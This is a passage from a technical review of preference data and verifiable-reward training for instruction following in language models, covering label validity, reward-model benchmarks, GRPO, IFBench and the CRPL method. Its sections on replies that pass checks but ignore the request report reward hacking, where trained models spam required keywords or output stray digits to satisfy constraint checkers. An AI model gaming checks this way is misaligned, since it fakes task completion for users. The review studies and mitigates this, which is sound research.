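In the hiking example, people preferred the 180-word reply to the 90-word one, and we then add "at most 100 words" to the prompt. We answer the first question by checking whether the trained model still prefers the long reply when the prompt contains no limit, and the second by counting words. To answer the third, someone has to read both replies with the limit in mind and choose between them.

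Sun and colleagues test the first question with the held-out human labels and rely on code for the second. They don't ask anyone the third, although the answer determines whether MAPL's or M-LIFT's labels are better. M-LIFT's label implies that most people would choose the short reply once the limit applies, while MAPL's implies only that fewer people would choose the long reply than without the limit. Suppose 70% preferred the long reply without the limit. If 55% still preferred it with the limit, MAPL's label would be right and M-LIFT's wrong. If only 20% did, both would be right, and the model would learn more from M-LIFT's.

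The test would not be expensive. One group of people could choose between the replies under the original prompts and another group under the constrained prompts. The 360 held-out pairs would be enough to estimate, to within about 5 percentage points, how often people agree with M-LIFT's reversed labels. MAPL's label concerns a change in the share of people who choose a given reply, so checking it for a single pair would take many judges, but the average change across all pairs would be easy to measure.

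Developers could also use a language model to decide where human judgements would be most informative. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preferences for text and audio, found that people agreed more with one another when AI ratings of the two replies differed more. Pairs with nearly equal AI ratings would therefore need more human judges.

### Whether the constraint labels are correct

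Programs work well for the second question when the constraints are things like word counts, provided that someone checks the programs. Checking them is harder when a language model writes them. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), a language model writes a checking function for each constraint and six test cases for that function. The function must pass more than 80% of the test cases, which means at least five.

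Six test cases are a weak check on a function. If the cases were typical and independent, a function that is right only 70% of the time would pass 42% of the time. After a failure, the model writes another function, which may then pass. The test cases may also reflect the same misunderstanding of the constraint as the function, since a language model writes both.

Even people don't always agree on whether a reply meets a constraint on style or content. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had 22 students judge whether replies met many kinds of constraints, with two students judging each reply. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67 in the first round and 0.87 in a later check, after discussion and correction.

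A separate group of people then repeated the task, which gave a human baseline for the language models. Finding violations was the hardest part. The F1 score for violations, which combines the share of real violations found with the share of reported violations that are real, was 0.74 for people, 0.68 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.53 for GLM-4.6, an open model. MuSC and Reverse Preference Optimization also work with constraints that no program can check, so such errors limit how far anyone can verify their labels.

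Agreement is higher when people are shown a label and asked whether it is right. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), which is about conflicting values rather than instruction following, annotators confirmed 98.29% of automatically generated labels in 200 scenarios. However, seeing the labels first may have made them more likely to agree.

### Whether people accept preferences derived from constraints

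IF-RewardBench also provides the closest available evidence on the third question. It contains 842 prompts with an average of 5.4 constraints. Wen and colleagues preferred one reply to another if, by the students' judgements, it did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. The pairs in M-LIFT and in MAPL's margin comparisons satisfy the same rule, because one reply always meets all the added constraints or the other meets none.

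Two annotators then reviewed each derived preference, and Wen and colleagues kept the 71.2% that both judged correct. The other 28.8% failed even though the rule for deriving preferences is cautious and the same model wrote all the replies to each prompt, which limits differences in general quality.

The annotators were told to look for two problems in particular. In the first, both replies broke a constraint but the supposed loser broke it less badly. MAPL can produce this when it weakens a preference, as in the earlier example with a 200-word minimum. M-LIFT can't, because its winning reply meets every constraint. In the second, the replies differed greatly in writing quality or style, or the loser was better in these respects. This problem affects both methods and is probably more common in OpenAssistant, where different volunteers wrote the replies.

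The 28.8% figure shows that people may not accept a preference even when every constraint has been judged correctly. It doesn't measure how often they would choose the other reply, because some discarded preferences were merely ambiguous and a single doubtful annotator was enough to remove a pair.

People can also judge the prompts, since a random combination of constraints may be valid but still be something no user would ask for. A human preference under such a prompt has little practical value. In *UNSPECIFIC* (2026), crowdworkers wrote 50 constraints for writing prompts, and workers then chose between human-written and synthetic constraints for the same prompt. The same comparison would show how natural MAPL's combinations look to readers.

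### Benchmarks for precise instruction following

Reward-model benchmarks usually avoid the conflict between constraints and quality. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built the Precise Instruction Following test in *RewardBench 2* from 160 prompts written by real users. They added one constraint to each prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u", and checked by hand that it made sense there. They then used programs to find one reply that met the constraint and three that didn't. The reward model has to give the compliant reply the highest score, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

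Malik and colleagues write in an appendix that it isn't clear in advance whether a poor reply that meets a constraint is better than a good reply that breaks it. They therefore took all four replies from the same model, removed the constraints that hurt quality most, and checked by hand that following the constraint had not made the chosen reply worse. Wen and colleagues list this benchmark's labels as synthetic, which omits the manual check.

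These precautions remove the cases where LIFT's and M-LIFT's labels are most doubtful. A high score shows that a reward model detects compliance when the replies are otherwise similar, but not how it scores them when the only compliant reply omits drinking water.

Reward models did poorly even in this easier setting. The table compares three that also appear in IF-RewardBench, where the score is a rank correlation. A score of 1 means that the model ranks the replies as the human judgements do, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

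| Reward model | RewardBench 2, all tests | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | IF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 66.3% | 0.133 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | 82.1% | 54.4% | 0.081 |
| Malik and colleagues' model, Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1% | 41.9% | 0.124 |

The Skywork model scored 98.4% at recognising off-topic replies in RewardBench 2 but only 66.3% on precise instructions. On IF-RewardBench it was close to chance, with a correlation of 0.133, which would mean ranking 57% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. This harder test has several constraints per prompt, many of them about style or situation, and often includes earlier turns of a conversation. Success with one added constraint that a program can check is therefore weak evidence of success on prompts with several constraints of different kinds. MAPL's synthetic test also uses verifiable constraints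 and may have the same limitation.

General language models did better than dedicated reward models, especially when they judged each constraint separately. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609 this way, compared with 0.755 for people. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.572 this way and 0.513 when it compared whole replies.

A high score on labelled pairs also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a better language model. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had two models score replies and used the scores to make preference pairs for DPO. One was a dedicated reward model that scored 94.3% on the original RewardBench, and the other was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 84.0%. The language model trained on Llama's pairs did better, by an average of 1.4 points across six benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* likewise found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went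 with worse results after training. Sun and colleagues don't report training a language model with their reward model, so it is unknown whether its two extra points of semantic quality would improve the result.

### How recent reward models mix human and synthetic pairs

Many developers now use human labels mainly to guide and check a much larger set of automatic ones. Liu and colleagues built Skywork-Reward-V2 this way. People labelled a small "gold" set with help from search engines and language models, and a group of language models labelled a "silver" set. Liu and colleagues trained the reward model on the silver pairs and used the gold pairs to find where it went wrong.

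Each gold pair then determined how many similar unlabelled pairs to add. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice, the number is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the model gets wrong brings in eight new ones, a pair at 60% brings in four, and a pair at 95% brings in one. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs, and automatic filtering then extended the training set to 26 million, chosen from a pool of 40 million.

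Only the labels are synthetic here. The prompts and replies already existed, so a person could have judged them too, which makes it straightforward to compare human and synthetic labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) takes 155,577 human-labelled pairs and has a language model label them again. It also creates two mixtures, one with 45,000 human and 110,000 synthetic labels and one with 77,000 of each. When the replies are identical, any difference between the trained reward models must come from the labels or from chance. The equivalent for MAPL would be to have people label some of the constrained prompts, then train one model on their labels and another on the program's.

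Another approach is to train on synthetic replies and keep human judgements for the test. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses 11,346 synthetic pairs, alone or combined with 2,979 pairs ranked by a weighted sum of ratings. The test set has 414 human-labelled pairs. Annotators judged 337 directly, and the rest follow from those judgements (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). These human labels cover the task the synthetic data is meant to teach, whereas MAPL's cover only prompts without the new constraints.

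Human feedback can also include more than a choice between two replies. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which have critiques derived from human feedback. A critique could record that the more useful reply was too long, which an ordinary preference label leaves out.

Combining datasets often helps overall, but it doesn't reliably help with constraints. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, on 80,000 pairs selected from existing preference datasets, and on both. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 72.8% on RewardBench 2 with both, compared with 69.4% and 70.5% with either alone. It scored 44.4% on precise instructions, no better than its 45.0% with the GPT-4o labels alone. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the same combination raised the score on precise instructions from 31.9% to 44.4%.

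Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, mixed human and synthetic pairs more evenly. They trained their reward model on 82,000 pairs, about 46,000 of them from the human-labelled datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Most of the rest appear to be synthetic. To make a synthetic pair, a language model rewrote the prompt to be slightly off-topic. A stronger model answered the rewritten prompt, and a weaker model answered the original. The weaker model's reply was the chosen one, so the reward model couldn't succeed just by recognising the more polished writing.

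These pairs teach a reward model to check whether a reply addresses the question, but not whether it has the right number of words. After Wang and colleagues used the reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter language model, the language model's score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 70.0% to 90.1%, but its prompt-level accuracy on IFEval fell from 70.8% to 50.1%. They attribute the drop to the similarity between their training prompts and IFEval's, and to the reward model giving higher scores for qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict constraints.

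## Direct rewards for verified constraints and controlled instruction changes, 2025 to 2026

Preference pairs may be unnecessary for verifiable constraints. If a program can check a constraint, such as a minimum of 120 words, developers can reward the model for each reply that passes, instead of showing it one reply that passes and one that fails. In direct comparisons, this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has taught models to follow familiar types of constraint better than DPO. However, it also rewards replies that meet the constraint and ignore the rest of the request.

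### How the reward works

For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies and a program scores them. The studies below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each reply with the rest of its group. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checks, gives the central formula. If reply $i$ in a group has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

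$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward, $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight replies to the hiking prompt with "at least 120 words" added, and two are long enough. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing reply gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the other six gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

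The developer needs only prompts and checking programs, not human labels. But *Checking the Checkers* points out that GRPO reinforces every reply a program accepts, including those the program should have rejected.

### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used this approach and built a new test for it. They suspected that many models had overfitted to the 25 constraint types in IFEval. Their test, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. People checked that each constraint suited its prompt.

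Training used 29 new types of constraint, none of which appear in IFBench, along with IFEval's 25. A program attached up to six constraints to each ordinary request, using a list of conflicts to avoid impossible combinations. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts. The reward is a weighted sum over the constraints that the reply meets.

Training started from a version of the open model Tülu 3 8B that had already gone through instruction tuning and DPO. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, and its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. Its score on IFBench's word-level constraints rose from 7.0% to 48.1%.

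The range of numbers used in the training constraints also affected scores. For example, models scored lower when training limits ranged from 20 to 40 sentences and test limits from 1 to 20 than when the two ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on a matching range, and often better. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt also worked better than training on up to three, although IFBench prompts contain at most two.

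### Rewards for tone and content

*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords. A language model, QwQ-32B, checks everything else, including qualities that simple code can't judge, such as whether a reply is friendly. The code and the model each give a score of 0 or 1, and the reward is the average of the two.

About 22,000 prompts were built from existing pairs of requests and replies. A language model described constraints that each reply already met, and a script added length limits based on the reply's actual length. Each prompt has 6.2 constraints on average, and because they come from an existing reply, at least one reply can probably meet them all. The original replies are not used in training.

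This training raised the strict prompt-level accuracy of the instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B on IFEval from 68.4% to 84.5%. The finished Tülu 3, trained with about 271,000 DPO pairs and some verifiable rewards, scored 79.7%.

Both kinds of check were necessary. The second row below leaves all constraints on style and content unchecked, although they make up about 78% of the training constraints:

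| Check used in training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4% | 63% |
| Code only | 74.7% | 59% |
| QwQ-32B for every constraint | 81.7% | 70% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 84.5% | 72% |

The judge, QwQ-32B, identified the compliant reply only 48.1% of the time in a pilot test on pairs of replies that differed in style or content, though giving both replies the same score presumably counted as a failure. During training, it ran on eight GPUs and took up about 80% of each step's time. A smaller judge with 7 billion parameters, trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts, needed one GPU and still brought the IFEval score to 80.0%.

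### Direct comparisons with DPO

Two teams each compared reinforcement learning with DPO, using the same prompts for both methods. Pyatkin and colleagues collected replies from five language models and kept 31,751 prompts for which one reply met every constraint and another broke at least one. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 replies to each of their synthetic prompts.

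| Starting model and test | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after instruction tuning, IFEval | 76.9% | 85.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B after instruction tuning, IFBench | 25.2% | 28.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B after instruction tuning and DPO, IFEval | 79.7% | 89.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B after instruction tuning and DPO, IFBench | 29.3% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (Guo and colleagues), IFEval | 71.5% | 83.7% |

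Reinforcement learning led by 9 to 12 points on IFEval, which tests constraint types used in training, but by only 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench. With 300 prompts, a score near 30% has a standard error of 2.6 points, so chance could explain both IFBench gaps.

The comparisons also differ in more than the use of pairs. In the first study, DPO trained on other models' replies, while reinforcement learning used the model's own. In the second, DPO left Qwen slightly below its starting score of 72.6%, probably because only 20% of the prompts had both a passing and a failing reply, which would be about 730 of the 3,625 in the training set. Kim and colleagues had used DPO with about 48,000 prompts and raised a similar model's score by 8 points. Eight rounds of DPO with new replies each time still left Qwen at 72.6%, so fresh replies alone don't explain the difference between the two methods.

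DPO still has a practical advantage because a developer can store the preference pairs and train on them repeatedly. Reinforcement learning requires the model to write new replies throughout training and a program or judge to score each one.

### Replies that pass the check but ignore the request

A program that checks only constraints can't distinguish a good answer from an empty one. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts asks for the best price for potted flowers, in a response of at least 972 words that includes four required keywords, uses another word five times and highlights six phrases. Their trained model repeated the required words in bold and never addressed the price.

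Guo and colleagues measured this behaviour with trap prompts. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets "like <<title>>", and a program checks whether the model just copies the placeholder. The failure rate on these traps peaked at 66% in training that used only scripts as checks. Adding a judge that checks whether the reply does what the user wanted reduced the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. It also lowered the IFEval score from 90.0% to 83.7%, so part of the score without the judge probably came from gaming.

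More recent models show a similar pattern. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how well replies to IFBench prompts answered the underlying request in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. When one prompt required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passes the program that checks the constraint. That reply scored 2 out of 10, while the model's answer to the same request without the constraint scored 9.3.

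They also trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five set-ups. Average compliance on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Even when a model had already met the constraints before training, the quality rating of its reply fell by 1.26 points, a drop that newly achieved compliance can't explain.

Some loss of quality is to be expected, because the judge rates the reply against the request without its constraints. Even the best tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word will be worse than an ordinary one. The low ratings therefore reflect both gaming and the unavoidable loss of quality from strange constraints.

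### A reward for staying close to a natural answer

Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, uses the model's probabilities as a rough measure of whether a reply still answers the request. Let $\ell(y)$ be the average log probability per token that the model from before this training assigns to reply $y$, given the request without constraints, $x$. A reply of five stray digits would score very low.

Before training, that model writes one reply with the constraints and one without. Their scores, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, mark the lower and upper ends of an acceptable range. With $r_{\text{ver}}$ for the share of constraints that the reply meets, the reward is

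$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell(y) < \ell_0 \\ r_{\text{ver}} + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell(y) \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r_{\text{ver}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\ell_0$ is −1.5 and $\ell_1$ is −0.8. A fully compliant reply at −1.1 receives a reward of 1.1, one at −3 receives 1, and one at −0.3 receives nothing. The upper limit is necessary because very predictable text also has a high probability. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded higher probability, a small model's replies grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and filled with repetition, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

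With CALIF, average compliance rose less than half as much as with the plain reward, to 34.6%, but quality stayed at 4.59. Using a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model instead worked poorly. In the smallest model, a penalty large enough to preserve quality raised compliance only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

### What a preference signal adds

Preference data can help measure overall quality, which a word counter cannot do. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with verifiable rewards alone, its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. They then added a reward model trained on preferences. Replies that met the constraints gained an extra point if the reward model scored them above 7 and lost half a point otherwise.

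The preference signal restored most of the general quality, raising AlpacaEval to 31.6%, but removed most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. IFBench fell from 44.6% to 30%, only 4.5 points above the starting score. A different weight might give a better balance.

Peng and colleagues' results also suggest that preference pairs contribute something that constraint checks don't. Their model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, but the finished Tülu 3 scored 39.9% and also led on MT-Bench, 7.5 to 7.0. The two models differed in training data as well as method, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the pairs.

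Preference data may be hard to avoid for subjective constraints. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which improves GRPO for prompts with several constraints, uses only rules that a program can check. It concludes that constraints on style would probably require a reward model or preference feedback, which introduce their own errors. Existing human rankings are useful here because they record judgements that nobody has managed to program.

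### CRPL: changing how much a constraint permits

In August 2026, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* returned to pairs, with tighter control over how the prompt changes. The method, CRPL, considers which replies a prompt permits before and after a change to one constraint. The new set of permitted replies can contain the old one or lie inside it, overlap it partly, or exclude it. If the original constraint is "at least 120 words", examples are:

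| Relation | Changed constraint | Lengths that meet both | Only the original | Only the changed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment, narrower | at least 200 words | 200 or more | 120 to 199 | none |
| Containment, wider | at least 80 words | 120 or more | none | 80 to 119 |
| Partial overlap | 100 to 150 words | 120 to 150 | 151 or more | 100 to 119 |
| Exclusion | at most 100 words | none | 120 or more | up to 100 |

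The paper claims that IOPO and MuSC cover only exclusion, but this doesn't fit MuSC. MuSC drops constraints from the prompt, so any reply that meets the full prompt also meets the reduced one, which makes the relation containment.

A language model, DeepSeek V3.1, splits each prompt into verifiable constraints and rewrites one constraint at a time for each relation. It skips rewrites that are impossible, such as a partly overlapping version of "Reply in English". To narrow that constraint, the model adds a second requirement, such as using only lowercase letters.

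In the printed instructions for this step, the text for narrowing a constraint is mistakenly repeated where the instructions for widening it and for excluding the original replies should be. If the program used the instructions as printed, it would have requested the same kind of change three times. It seems more likely that the mistake was made only in copying them into the appendix.

### The sampling rule

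The chosen reply must meet the prompt in question, and the rejected reply must meet only the other prompt. Take the partial overlap in the table and three replies of 180, 110 and 130 words:

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least 120 words | 180 words | 110 words |
| At least 120 words | 130 words | 110 words |
| 100 to 150 words | 110 words | 180 words |
| 100 to 150 words | 130 words | 180 words |

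The first and third rows contain the same replies with opposite labels, as in Reverse Preference Optimization. The 130-word reply wins under both prompts. Together, the pairs penalise replies that are too short for one prompt and replies that are too long for the other, so always preferring the longer or shorter reply isn't enough.

The paper spells out the rule only for partial overlap. For exclusion, the rule leaves only the two opposite pairs, the same format as an IOPO example. For containment, it gives pairs only for the stricter prompt. For example, if one prompt asks for at least 200 words and the other for at least 120, a 210-word reply is preferred to a 130-word reply under the stricter prompt. The looser prompt has no rejected reply, because every reply that meets the 200-word minimum also meets the 120-word minimum.

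### Checking each constraint with generated code

CRPL uses the model-written checking functions described earlier, one for each constraint. The paper compares them with two alternatives on replies to 108 IFEval prompts, using IFEval's programs as the standard. Of these replies, 81 complied and 27 did not.

| Method | Compliant replies wrongly failed | Non-compliant replies wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
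| One function per constraint | 15 of 81 | 0 of 27 |
| One function for the whole prompt | 34 of 81 | 0 of 27 |
| A language model as judge | 29 of 81 | 4 of 27 |

Separate functions made the fewest errors, but they still marked 19% of compliant replies as non-compliant. Such an error can waste a good reply. It can also mislabel the preference data, because if a function wrongly marks a reply as breaking the original constraint, and the reply also meets the changed one, CRPL can use it as the rejected reply for a prompt that it satisfies.

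### CRPL's results

The main experiments use DPO on 12,000 examples. For IFEval, the paper uses 433 prompts for training and the other 108 for testing. For IFBench, it uses 2,000 of the training prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues released and tests on IFBench itself. FollowBench includes constraints on style and content, and GPT-4o-mini judges the replies. The scores below are for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and show how often a reply met every constraint.

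| Training | IFEval, held-out prompts | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 26.5% | 50.9% |
| Rejection sampling | 75.7% | 24.8% | 46.2% |
| AutoIF | 74.1% | 31.3% | 52.5% |
| CRPL, IFEval prompts | 90.7% | 32.0% | 55.4% |
| CRPL, IFBench training prompts | 82.2% | 34.9% | 57.5% |

Rejection sampling pairs replies that pass a check with replies that fail it. AutoIF does the same with prompts and checking code that a language model writes.

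The gain is larger on IFEval (19.5 points) than on IFBench (8.4 points) because the held-out IFEval prompts contain the same types of constraint as the training prompts, while IFBench tests types that its training prompts leave out. CRPL therefore improved the model's ability to apply familiar constraints to new requests far more than its ability to follow new constraints. CRPL's lead over AutoIF on IFBench, 3.6 points on 294 prompts, could be chance, and the two methods scored about the same with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

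The FollowBench gains of 4.5 and 6.6 points are encouraging because CRPL trains only on constraints that code can check. Llama gained 3.6 and 5.7 points. However, none of the four tests measures the overall quality of replies to ordinary requests, which verifiable rewards had lowered.

The source of the replies may explain part of CRPL's lead. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote both replies in each CRPL pair. For rejection sampling, DeepSeek wrote the chosen replies and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, so the model could lower the loss by imitating DeepSeek's style. In an online version of DPO, where the model being trained wrote all the replies, CRPL raised Qwen's IFEval score only to 76.9%.

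AutoIF's baseline IFEval score is also inconsistent. It is 74.1% in one table and 84.1% in another, and the higher figure would cut CRPL's lead from 16.6 points to 6.6. The lower figure is more plausible, since AutoIF met 81.0% of individual constraints in both tables, and meeting every constraint in a prompt is normally harder.

Stronger models benefited less. Qwen2.5 14B Instruct's IFEval score rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, and Qwen3 8B's score barely changed from 89.4%.

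The paper also compares CRPL with models that Peng and colleagues trained using verifiable rewards. Their Tülu 3 model scored 85.0% on the held-out IFEval prompts and 53.4% on FollowBench, a little below CRPL. But it started from a weaker model, so the comparison doesn't show which method improves a model more.

### Which changes matter

Removing any relation from CRPL lowered the IFEval score:

| Data | IFEval, held-out prompts |
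|---|---|
| All relations | 90.7% |
| Without narrower constraints | 85.9% |
| Without wider constraints | 84.7% |
| Without partial overlap | 84.3% |
| Without exclusion | 82.9% |

One test prompt is worth 0.9 points, so each removal lowered the score by the equivalent of about five to eight prompts. That supports using a mixture, but the ranking of the four relations depends on two or three prompts. The paper doesn't report whether the removed examples were replaced, so a smaller dataset could also account for part of the loss.

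In a separate test with partial overlap alone, removing any one of the four kinds of pair lowered the score from 81.3% to between 77.1% and 79.2%. Each drop again amounts to only a few prompts.

### Rewriting poor instructions before making pairs

CRPL changes what a prompt asks for. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, also from August 2026, Lee, Lee and Chang instead try to keep the task and state it more clearly. They worry that an ambiguous or incomplete prompt may produce only bad replies, because choosing the better of two bad replies gives the model little to learn from.

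For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. The model in training writes two replies, and a reward model called ArmoRM scores them.
2. If the lower score is below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the prompt on seven criteria: clarity, specificity, completeness, safety, answerability, conciseness and consistency of format. It explains each rating.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt using this feedback, and the model writes two new replies.
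4. These steps repeat up to three times. ArmoRM then picks the chosen reply.

Lee and colleagues applied this to 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and trained two models with DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference model. The figures below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Model and method | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 11.9% | 18.8% |
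| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 15.9% | 20.3% |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 13.0% | 14.6% |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 16.8% | 17.4% |

Llama benefited much more than Mistral. For Llama with DPO, discarding weak prompts instead of rewriting them gave a win rate of 9.0%, and general paraphrasing gave 9.8%, both worse than training on the original data. When GPT-4o rewrote every prompt once, including the detailed criteria raised the win rate from 16.2% to 19.5%.

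### Dependence on the reward model

The procedure uses ArmoRM both to select the prompts that need rewriting and to label the resulting pairs. If ArmoRM is biased toward certain replies, such as long or fluent ones, the procedure could produce prompts that elicit them and then reward the model for writing them.

Lee and colleagues tested this by labelling the pairs with an OpenAssistant reward model instead of ArmoRM. The gain for Llama with DPO shrank from 6.9 points to 2.2, and its win rate on MT-Bench fell from 41.9% to 40.9%, though most other scores rose. Much of the original gain therefore seems to depend on using ArmoRM for the labels, either because it labels more accurately or because its scoring preferences match the prompts it selected. ArmoRM still selected the prompts, so the test doesn't remove the dependence completely.

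The human checks were small. On 30 examples, ArmoRM's decision about whether to rewrite a prompt matched the majority of three people 76.7% of the time. Its choice between replies matched the majority's 71.4% of the time.

People judged that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the core task. Even a small change can matter when a prompt contains precise constraints. For example, a clearer version that replaces "at most 100 words" with "briefly" would no longer teach the limit. Lee and colleagues didn't test constraint following. In further experiments, where the model generated new data during training, some MT-Bench scores fell slightly, and they found that the drops often came from tasks with strict output formats.
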